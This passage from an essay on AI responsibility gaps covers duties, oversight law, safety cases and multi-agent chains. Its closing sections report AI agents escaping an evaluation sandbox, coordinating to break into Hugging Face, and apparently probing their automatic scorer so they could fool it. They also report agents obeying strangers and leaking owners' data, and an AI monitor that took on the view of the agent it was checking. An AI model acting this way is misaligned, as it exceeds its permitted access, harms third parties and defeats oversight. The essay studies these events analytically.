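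These checks would probably miss the technology manager's gap. Her company may have given every duty it recognises to a named person with plenty of time for it, but may not recognise protecting political freedom as a duty. To discover that, somebody has to ask people outside the company what worries them about its products.

### Can one be responsible for what one can't control?

An engineer might object that she can't have a duty to prevent harm from a system whose behaviour she can't control. Matthias used lack of control to argue that nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. If the same reasoning applied to duties about the future, nobody would have a duty to prevent the harms he described either, and there would be no responsibility gap because those harms would just be bad luck.

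In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue that forward-looking responsibility requires less control than this objection assumes. They start from Robert Goodin's analysis of what it means to see to it that something happens. A person has to satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change or replace it if it doesn't. She doesn't have to do the thing herself, and it may not happen even if she does all of this.

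The director of a public transport company is responsible for the safety of her passengers, so she must make sure that the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and maintains them regularly. If a storm or terrorist attack that she couldn't prevent kills passengers, she may still have completely fulfilled her responsibility, and it was still right to give it to her. Van de Poel and Sand conclude that others can assign someone responsibility for an outcome if she knows at least one workable process that leads to it, and can monitor that process and intervene so that it succeeds under normal circumstances.

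The head of the housing office seems to meet this standard. She can't predict what the agents will write, but she can find out how old the register is and hold back letters until someone has looked at them. The standard is harder to apply to a new AI model because it's unclear what counts as normal. A bus company knows roughly how rare storms are, so it can treat them as exceptions. But if a model keeps encountering situations that nobody tested, its failures there are part of its normal operation, and the developer can't treat them as exceptions. A developer that knows of no process to keep such a model safe doesn't meet the conditions at all. This hardly excuses it, since it can still decide not to run the model.

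People can also take on a responsibility before they have the control it requires. In van de Poel and Sand's example, a woman worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. Road safety is the city's job, and it would be unreasonable for others to make her responsible for it, because she has no power to lower the speed limit or install traffic lights. But if the city does nothing, she can decide to make road safety her responsibility, and then put up warning signs, organise her neighbours or run for the council. She only has to reasonably believe that she can acquire the control she needs.

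Such commitments are usually voluntary and often admirable. Van de Poel and Sand compare them to promises, which people should not make if they can't keep them or if keeping them would mean neglecting other duties. But taking responsibility may sometimes be morally required. This is more likely when the problem is more serious and urgent, when someone has or could acquire unique abilities to deal with it, and when she is connected to it, for example because she helped cause it or has authority over it. All of these considerations apply to a company that trains a dangerous model and is the only one that can examine it.

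Unlike the woman with the traffic problem, however, a company that trains a model first and hopes to control it later creates the danger it promises to manage. The cars would be there whether or not she took responsibility for them, so her campaign can only help. Van de Poel and Sand have a related worry about climate engineering, where attempts to gain control could introduce new and unacceptable risks. Their argument supports a duty to work on controlling AI systems, but it doesn't show that a company may go ahead before it has that control.

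### Training and safety culture

Teaching could help people who don't see a duty or don't know how to fulfil it, but engineering education doesn't reliably provide it. *How would you handle this?*, a paper on involving patients in engineering research, discusses Erin Cech's idea of a "culture of disengagement", in which engineers decide which concerns belong to a technical problem and set aside the rest, often including public welfare. Cech surveyed students at four American colleges and found that their concern for public welfare declined during their engineering degrees.

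Some students clearly care. In the interviews for *"Antisocial Today and Also Always"?*, a study of how engineering students think about healthcare robots, one participant complained that people learn to recognise breathing trouble by blue skin, which may not be visible on darker skin. Another said that he would stand up for his beliefs if he found something unethical in a design. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because such things are easy to say in an interview, and the soldiers in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example would presumably have said the same before anyone put them under pressure.

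Aviation is the usual model for training people to act under pressure. In December 1978 a United Airlines plane ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough, and the captain did not respond properly. Airlines then developed training now called crew resource management, which teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. American pilots can also report their mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

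Flying has become much safer since then, but partly because of better engines, instruments and navigation. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of crew resource management training. Crews mostly liked the training, learned from it and behaved better afterwards, often in simulators, which is decent evidence that training changes what people do. The evidence that it prevents accidents is weaker, because the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer.

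Aviation also shows how commercial pressure can undermine a safety culture. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. A 2020 congressional report described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the regulator perceived potential undue pressure. These employees had the skill and a formal role, and they worked in an industry famous for its safety culture.

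Training helps an overseer who lacks skill. It can also make her quicker, but 42 seconds will still be too short to read a file. If she lacks power, training may teach her to object, but this only helps if someone has to listen. In a cockpit, the person who has to listen sits beside the one objecting and would die in the same crash, whereas an executive who overrules a worried engineer is usually in no danger.

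### Competent overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these duties law. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also suspend use of the system and inform the provider if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much.

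The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the housing office and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so nobody has yet seen how well they work.

In the housing case, the office and the vendor each left the checking to the other. Article 26 would address this by requiring the office to name an overseer who understands the score and can stop a letter without the vendor's permission. Article 27 would also require the office, before first using the system, to assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and set out how it would oversee the agents.

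The Act's weak point is that it does not guarantee overseers enough time. The "necessary support" it requires could include enough hours and colleagues, but it sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. An office could appoint a well-trained lawyer with full authority to stop any letter and still give her 600 files a day.

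Ben Green examined 41 earlier policies of this kind, which require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also warned that such policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. The Tempe crash fits his conclusion rather well. Vasquez could brake at any time and needed no special skill to see a pedestrian, but Uber relied on her to stay alert while the car did almost all the driving. Appointing an overseer closes the gap only if an ordinary person could do the job, and the organisation should test this before relying on one.

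### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested it as one way for developers of the most capable AI models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer then has to show that a model is safe, whereas usually someone else has to show that it is dangerous.

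In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that no frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, should continue without structured safety documentation. The proposal asks for less than its title might suggest, because OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. It said that new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable, which makes it difficult to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

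Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's rules for reviewing training runs. The team writes a safety case, and a colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report. The team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

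The best idea here is to stop by default when an overseer runs out of time. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. Under the September guidelines, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert before the deadline. In Tempe, by contrast, the car kept driving while its operator did nothing. The safeguard can still fail if a tired employee acknowledges an alert without understanding it.

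Lack of skill is harder to fix. A dissent report can expose a weak argument, but its writer may understand the model no better than the people who trained it. Safety cases can also go badly wrong, as one did for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and left many of the hazards open or unclassified. A safety case can't replace active responsibility, because it depends on the active responsibility of the people who write and check it.

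OpenAI has shown that it is sometimes willing to stop. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. OpenAI gave something up each time, which makes these decisions better evidence of its motivation than any guideline. They don't show that safety cases work, because the summer pause came before the guidelines and ordinary testing was enough to reveal the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

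A veto gives the reviewers formal power, but all the reviewers whom Bu names work for the company. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to advance from one stage of development to the next. OpenAI says only that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee these decisions. The company has also argued that a developer that holds back on its own can lose ground to competitors, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports. The reviewers know about this risk too. To address it, OpenAI proposes common thresholds that every developer would have to meet before going further, but it has left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

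## Are these really four separate problems?

If a developer skipped its safety review and the model then did harm, somebody at the company would probably be to blame for neglecting a duty. This makes an active responsibility gap and a culpability gap look less independent than their definitions suggest. One way to test whether each of the four gaps can occur on its own is to look for a case of it in which the other three are absent.

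### One gap at a time

A gap in active responsibility can occur without the other three, as in the earlier case where nobody checks the housing register for a year but every entry happens to be right. Since there are no errors, nobody is looking for someone to blame or asking for an explanation. The council could question the head of the office at any time, and she could truthfully say that nobody checks.

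For answerability, suppose the office checks its register every month, but the tax authority sends it a false income figure that no reasonable check would have caught, and the family's payment stops. This is an accident, so no one is to blame. The council questions the head of the office in private, learns the whole story and makes her pay the arrears. But a national law against benefit fraud forbids her to tell anyone else where the figure came from, so the family gets its money back without ever learning why the payment stopped.

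The public accountability case keeps the monthly checks and the false figure but drops the secrecy law. A clerk traces the figure within an hour, phones the family and apologises, and does the same for three hundred other families. But a national reform has turned the housing office into an independent foundation. The council can't question it, the city's auditors can't examine it, and the courts see only individual letters. Every family has an explanation, but nobody with any power over the foundation can ask why the same thing happened three hundred times.

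A culpability gap is much harder to isolate. It would require a case in which everyone took proper care, the family got a full explanation and the council had all the powers it needed, yet somebody still seemed to deserve blame. But when the first three conditions are met, a stopped payment looks like bad luck, for which nobody deserves blame.

The best attempt uses a puzzle about group decisions. Da Silva discusses Philip Pettit's case of a three-member committee that imposes a pay cut each member would have opposed. In a housing version, three employees vote on the agents' recommendation, and the payment stops only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

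| Employee | Is the income entry current? | Is the income over the limit? | Is the family outside the hardship rule? | Would she stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bea | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The office stops it |

All three employees think the family should keep its payment, but the payment stops. Each read the file carefully and voted honestly. Their votes are on record, so the family can see exactly what happened, and the council can question all three and change the procedure.

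It feels as if someone should be to blame for this, but the feeling isn't very stable. The obvious candidate is the person who chose the voting rule. Legal scholars described the trap in the early 1990s. If the office should have known about it, that person was careless and can be blamed, and a precaution was missing too. If the office could not have been expected to know, the case starts to look like an accident again.

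A culpability gap therefore depends on an intuition that blame is due, and closing the other three gaps tends to weaken that intuition. The other gaps are easier to verify, because one can find out whether the family got a reason or whether the council had the power to ask. Culpability gaps may still occur, since the intuition may survive in graver cases, such as when a machine kills people and its makers could not have known it was dangerous. But anyone who claims to have found a culpability gap should first check whether people are really upset about a missing explanation, a powerless council or a precaution that nobody took.

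### Does neglect always leave someone to blame?

According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, a person who is obliged to do something has a forward-looking responsibility. Once the time for doing it has passed, she is responsible in the backward-looking sense and becomes a candidate for praise or blame, depending on whether she did it. Baum and colleagues rely on a similar principle from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, that what people have to answer for depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. One could conclude that an active responsibility gap always excludes a culpability gap, since whoever neglected the duty would be culpable for negligence.

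The two gaps don't always exclude each other, since a candidate for blame may have an excuse. Even if they did, they would still be different gaps, and it would follow only that no single harm could involve all four.

A person may not know about her duty, through no fault of her own. Suppose a new data manager asks who checks the register, and the vendor, having honestly misread an ambiguous contract, assures her in writing that it does the checking. Checking is in fact her job and nobody is doing it, but it is hard to see what else she should have done. Ignorance doesn't always excuse people. The philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for a culpable act that leaves a person knowing less than she should, such as throwing away a report because it might contain bad news.

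*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies this idea to a radiologist who defers to an opaque diagnostic system. It argues that if she uses the system, she loses insight into the basis of the diagnosis, and if she refuses, she is left with ordinary human error and bias. The paper concludes that she is benighted, and culpably ignorant of something, whatever she does. "Culpably" seems too strong. If every option leaves her ignorant of something and she picks the one with better evidence behind it, she has done nothing wrong, and her remaining ignorance looks like a good excuse.

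In other cases nobody assigned the duty. The housing office and the vendor may each have had good reason to think the other was checking the register, and they share no manager who could have given the job to one of them. Stephanie Collins, whose work on groups Da Silva discusses, separates gaps in duty from gaps in blame. She thinks duty gaps arise from responsibility gaps but are easier to deal with. That seems right for the register, because the two organisations can still agree on who will check it from now on, but nobody can make someone deserve blame for last year.

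A person may also know her duty but lack the means to fulfil it, like the reviewer who has 42 seconds for each file. She isn't negligent if she misses a stale entry.

The objector can trace each of these cases further up the organisation, to whoever gave the reviewer 600 files a day or signed the ambiguous contract. This often works, and it is how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks find indirect blame where others see a gap. But the people higher up may have good reasons too. The manager may have asked for ten reviewers and received money for one, and the council may have refused the rest because it had to keep a homeless shelter open. The files still go unread, although nobody has done anything clearly wrong. Sceptics will call the resulting harm an accident, and others will call it a culpability gap. An active responsibility gap is therefore a reason to look for someone to blame, but there may be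 no one to find.

Someone can also reject culpability gaps altogether and still think the other gaps are a serious problem. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, rejects culpability gaps on much the same grounds as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, but finds gaps in accountability and in active responsibility, and considers them more pressing.

### Is answerability part of blame?

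Angela Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. If she is right, a culpable person is just an answerable person with a bad answer, and listing culpability and answerability separately seems to count one kind of responsibility twice.

On Smith's view, everyone who is culpable is answerable, but many answerable people, such as Kiener's lorry driver, aren't culpable. So nobody may be culpable for a harm even though several people are answerable for it.

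There can also be an answerability gap without a culpability gap. Suppose a vendor's engineer knew about the stale entries, hid the fact and now refuses to talk. Smith and Shoemaker would presumably both say that she is answerable and deserves blame, but the family still hasn't heard from her. Smith is concerned with whether it makes sense to ask someone for her reasons, whereas an answerability gap also exists when it makes sense to ask and nobody replies. So the dispute between Smith and Shoemaker matters less for the list of gaps than one might expect.

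Da Silva points out that if there are several kinds of responsibility, as Shoemaker thinks, closing one gap does not guarantee that another is closed. He also reports Daniel Tigard's argument that giving reasons can deal with some apparent gaps in accountability, by which Tigard means something close to blame. This can happen when an official explains the false income figure, the family sees that nobody did anything wrong, and its anger fades. The explanation has shown the family that it had no reason to look for a culprit. If the official had instead found the engineer's hidden emails, the same kind of explanation would have given the family someone to blame.

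Shoemaker's view could also add an attributability gap to the list, because he recognises a kind of responsibility that concerns what an action shows about someone's character. A letter from an AI agent can be heartless even though nobody in the office is. It is doubtful that the family is owed a person to attribute the heartlessness to, so this probably isn't a fifth gap. But the number of gaps does depend partly on one's theory of responsibility.

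### Is a council more than another audience?

Public accountability can look like ordinary answerability to a more important audience. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* calls the public accountability gap a variation of the moral accountability gap, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves introduce public accountability as a specific form of accountability.

The usual reply, that a forum can also judge and impose consequences, is true but incomplete, because private people can do the same. The family can decide that the clerk behaved badly and refuse to speak to her again. A council differs mainly in acting on behalf of people the decision didn't affect, and with legal powers. A neighbour has no claim to know why one family lost its payment, but as a resident of the city she has a claim, through the council, to know whether the office works properly. The family can accept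 an apology and let the matter drop, but this doesn't settle anything between the office and the council.

Robodebt is a real case of answerability without public accountability. The people who won their appeals at the tribunal got an answer, but the scheme kept running for everyone else.

The objection is right about one part of public accountability, the duty to explain. If the head of the housing office doesn't know why the agents stopped a payment, she can't tell the family or the council, so both gaps have the same cause. Better logs might close both. But if the council lacks the power to question or penalise the vendor, perfect logs would help the family but still wouldn't let the council hold the vendor to account.

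### How one gap leads to another

The cases with a single gap were somewhat contrived, relying on details such as a secrecy law or a national reform. In practice, several gaps usually occur together, because each tends to cause others.

A lack of active responsibility often leads to the other gaps. Nobody can explain what an AI agent did months ago unless somebody decided beforehand to keep its logs. Neglected checks can also give other people a legitimate excuse. If an engineer never runs a test that would have revealed a fault, the colleagues who rely on her report won't know about the fault either, and their ignorance may be blameless even if hers isn't.

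Missing explanations then make it hard to know whether anyone was at fault. Without records, the family can't tell whether an engineer concealed a problem or had no way of knowing about it. Both cases look like a culpability gap, although the engineer deserves blame in the first. If the council can't establish who did what either, it may punish nobody or pick whoever is easiest to reach.

Khomkhunsorn describes the accountability gap as partly psychological and thinks it also makes the active responsibility gap worse. People who rely heavily on an automated system may stop seeing its results as their own, which Mary Cummings called a "moral buffer" between people and their actions. They may then fail to realise that others can rightly hold them to account for those results because of their role. An official who thinks of the letters as the system's has little reason to wonder about the register.

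A culpability gap can also weaken active responsibility, because people who expect to be blamed for carelessness have a reason to be careful. But if the threat of blame is too strong, the people who know what happened may keep quiet about it. Trying to close the culpability gap can therefore open an answerability gap.

### What happens when people can report without blame

Aviation has long experience with this problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots through a new internal reporting programme, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The US regulator set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that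 could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead and removing the names.

Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers and pilots to report incidents, protected them from punishment for what they reported, and made it an offence to breach a report's confidentiality. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or working under the influence of drink or drugs. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry group, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

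Most of these incidents had presumably been happening unreported before, since controllers can't have become sixty times more careless in a year. It is less clear how much of the increase in reports was due to the protection, because the law also penalised people who failed to report.

There is similar evidence from medicine. In *Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight units of two hospitals. She expected better-led teams to make fewer mistakes, but units whose nurses rated their leadership more highly had higher rates of detected errors. Interviews suggested this was because nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while those in others expected to get into trouble and kept quiet. The study was small and could not show that the open units were safer, but it does show that a low error count can mean people are afraid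 to report mistakes.

This supports the claim that blame can silence people. It also shows how different the gaps are, because the remedy trades some blame for more explanation. But most of the explanation goes to a regulator or research agency, and the confidentiality that encourages a controller to speak also keeps her report from the passengers. A family that wanted to know why a plane nearly crashed would be no better off. The reports mainly improve active responsibility, since they let someone fix a confusing instruction before it kills people.

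Such a system would help AI companies only where somebody already knows about a problem. An air traffic controller who lets two aircraft get too close usually notices it. OpenAI took almost two months to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and during that time nobody would have reported it, even with a promise that no one would be punished.

### Other ways to divide the problem

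Engineers have divided the problem differently. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes three gaps in the development of autonomous systems. The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do, which is partly unspoken and ambiguous, and the explicit specification engineers build from. The responsibility gap is the difference between helping to cause an outcome and having the kind of control that makes someone morally accountable for it. A liability gap exists when injured people have to bear their own losses because the normal conditions for making a manufacturer, operator or user pay are not met.

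All three have the same root causes: the environment and the system are both too complex to predict, and people transfer decisions to the system. A self-driving car shows how these produce a semantic gap. Nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street, so engineers use machine learning instead of writing a rule for every situation. But the car may rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and only 26% likely in the next, even though the two frames look the same to a person. The engineers no longer have to specify everything the car should do, but they have to show that it learned what they intended. They can make this easier by restricting the car to certain stretches of motorway, but this also makes the car less useful.

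The semantic gap adds something to the list because it explains how careful, well-meaning people can build a harmful system, which a list of kinds of responsibility doesn't explain by itself. In Tempe, everybody involved presumably wanted the car not to hit people, but its software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In the housing case, the office wants to stop payments to families that no longer qualify, but the agents stop payments to families whose scores are too low. Nobody notices the difference until an entry is out of date.

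Burton and colleagues mainly have accidents and injuries in mind, and their division works less well for other cases. Robodebt's program did what officials wanted, so there was no gap between intention and specification. None of the three gaps covers the ignored legal advice or the forums that lacked facts or power.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is difficult to identify who is to blame. A control misalignment exists when control is wrongly distributed, which is closely related to the control gap he and Hindriks described earlier.

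This helps in practice because it separates two tasks that people can confuse when they say "nobody is responsible". If an engineer hid a fault and the logs are missing, there is an epistemic gap, and an investigator should look for evidence. If the only reviewer has 42 seconds per file, control is in the wrong place, and the office should change the work even if nobody has been harmed yet. Neither task requires deciding whether blame can be due when nobody deserves it.

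But neither concept covers the family that was given no reason after a blameless accident. There is no culprit, and the people in charge may have had all the control they should have had, yet the family still wants to know why its payment stopped. Veluwenkamp could consistently call this a different problem and leave it to others, but anyone who examined the housing office using only his two concepts would miss it.

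| Division | What it brings out in the housing case | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci: four gaps | The family's missing reason and the council's missing powers, besides blame and care | The difference between what the office wanted and what the agents do; who bears the cost |
| Burton and colleagues: semantic, responsibility and liability gaps | A score that stands in badly for whether a family qualifies, and a family left with the arrears | The council, and people who don't see a duty as theirs |
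| Veluwenkamp: epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments | Missing evidence about fault, and a reviewer who can't really review | Reasons owed to the family when nobody is at fault; the council's power to penalise the vendor |
| Khomkhunsorn: accountability and active responsibility gaps | Officials who no longer see the letters as their own | Blame that seems due although nobody was negligent |

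Da Silva has a more general objection to the four-part list. He thinks its items have different causes and raise different concerns, so they don't clearly fit together, and solving the others would leave the original mismatch over responsibility in place. For example, an explanation doesn't obviously help someone who wants redress. He is right that fixing one gap doesn't fix another. That is a reason to distinguish the four gaps, but not to study them separately, because addressing one can make another worse. If a city dealt only with blame, it might dismiss the first clerk who admitted a mistake, and the next clerk to find a stale entry would then have good reason not to report it.

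## What happens to each gap when harm comes from a long chain of AI agents?

Three agents produced the letter in the housing case, and an employee could have checked each agent's work in a morning. Longer chains are harder to follow. One agent receives a goal, splits it into sub-tasks and passes them to other agents, which may split them again. Most instructions then come from software instead of a person, and the agents may belong to several companies that have never dealt with one another.

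### Fifty careful steps

Suppose the office's next system takes 50 steps to decide on a family's payment. Each step is right 99% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The decision is right only if every step is right, and the chance of that is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%. The office therefore gets about four in ten decisions wrong. For it to get 99% of decisions right, each step could fail only about once in 5,000 times.

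The result assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If all the agents run on the same model, they may fail on the same files. In the extreme case, they all fail on the same 1% of files, and the chain is right 99% of the time. If no two agents ever fail on the same file, the chain is right only half the time. A later agent may also catch an earlier mistake, but it will be bad at this if it shares the weaknesses of the agent before it.

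Blame tends to shift to the person who assembled the chain. Everyone who built a step can show that it met a reasonable standard, so none of them seems to be to blame, but the person who joined the steps could have done the multiplication or tried the system on a hundred old files. If an agent chose the steps itself, and chose different ones for each family, the best candidate for blame is whoever allowed this without testing the results.

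Explaining a decision is also harder. A mistake at step 12 looks like an ordinary input at step 13, so honest accounts of the other 49 steps may not help the family. Several companies might certify to the council that each of the 50 steps is 99% accurate, but unless someone has measured the whole chain, the council might still not know that the office gets four decisions in ten wrong. Even if every step has a conscientious owner, it may be nobody's job to take that measurement.

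### Owners, providers and strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several people can influence the same agent. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and a shared chat server, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. The study distinguishes an agent's owner, who sets it up and can withdraw its permissions, from the provider of the underlying model and from non-owners, meaning anyone else who talks to it.

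The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

When an agent gives a stranger its owner's private emails, the stranger who asked for them, the owner who gave the agent access and the provider that trained the model all contributed to the harm. A stranger who meant to steal the emails deserves blame, but that doesn't excuse an owner who never restricted the agent. It is harder to say who is responsible if the agent picked up the unsafe practice from another agent, because the two owners may not know of each other. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could also rewrite their own instruction files, so an owner could not be sure that her agent was still following what she had written.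 Shapira and colleagues leave open who is responsible and ask lawyers and policymakers to take up the question.

The study shows that such failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers were looking for them. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely worked on their own for long, even when their owners told them to. A few months later, OpenAI's agents did far more without anybody asking.

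### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in a closed environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private code.

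According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

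The agents divided up the work much as a company would. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that one agent. The agents' errors were far from independent. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours joined the attack, so having more agents did not provide more checks.

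OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes what its staff had noticed beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and forbidden access to the internet | No response that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a message board that agents in the evaluation are using | On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
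| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Staff take the service offline and block the known weaknesses, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert points to the same evaluation | OpenAI investigates and soon stops the evaluation |
| 20 July | Investigators find a link to the break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

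### Could anyone have foreseen it?

People can be to blame for a harm even if they could not have predicted its details. Probably nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack this particular company. But by 5 July, responders knew that agents in this evaluation had taken over a system they were not supposed to control, so it was fairly obvious that they might do something similar again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

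OpenAI can reply that it blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and that the agents then found one nobody knew about. This is a weak excuse, since the test was meant to measure how well the agents could find such weaknesses. OpenAI reported that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the responders had connected the June alert with the board more than a week earlier. Whether the leaders' ignorance excuses them depends partly on whether they should have made sure that such news reached them.

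If companies can be moral agents, OpenAI is a strong candidate for blame. It is unclear from the public record whether any individual is to blame. In its report, OpenAI does not say who advised letting the June run continue, who approved the restart in July, what those people knew, or whether they could have decided otherwise. For now this looks like what Veluwenkamp calls an epistemic gap, because the missing facts might well show that someone was careless. The case is therefore not good evidence that blame was due but nobody deserved it.

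### Who explained it, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its own role on the day it found the connection. OpenAI then gave a presentation at a security conference on 5 August and published its report on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the report was 37 pages long and the analysis by METR and Redwood was 91. OpenAI explained itself much more quickly here than it did over the Medicare breach.

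The two reports disagree about why the agents did it. OpenAI said they were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, because many had already worked out that their tasks were impossible.

METR had read far more of the agents' reasoning than any outsider, but it couldn't be sure of its conclusion. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

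The people involved also owe Hugging Face their reasons. Somebody decided that testing could resume on 7 July, and Hugging Face can reasonably ask why. In its report, OpenAI describes the agents' movements almost hour by hour but gives no reasons for that decision, and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. METR could not supply the reasons because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and internal investigation. An answerability gap therefore remains, though OpenAI could close most of it by explaining its staff's reasoning.

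### Who could demand an account

Members of Congress from both parties asked OpenAI for information. Ogles (2026), who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Sam Altman on 31 July. The Office of Rep. Casar asked for the agents' logs and received an answer on 31 August that mainly referred to material OpenAI had already made public. Casar called the answer insufficient, but a letter from a single member doesn't oblige a company to hand anything over.

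The Senate's inquiry carries more weight because a subcommittee is behind it. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, sent Altman 16 questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 1 October. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI faces US Senate probe into Hugging Face hack* reports that Hawley accused OpenAI of redacting important details and called it "reckless" for continuing to test after detecting rogue behaviour. It isn't clear from press reports whether OpenAI answered in time.

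Chris Painter, METR's president, told the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley plans a bill that would make companies liable for recklessly designed agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

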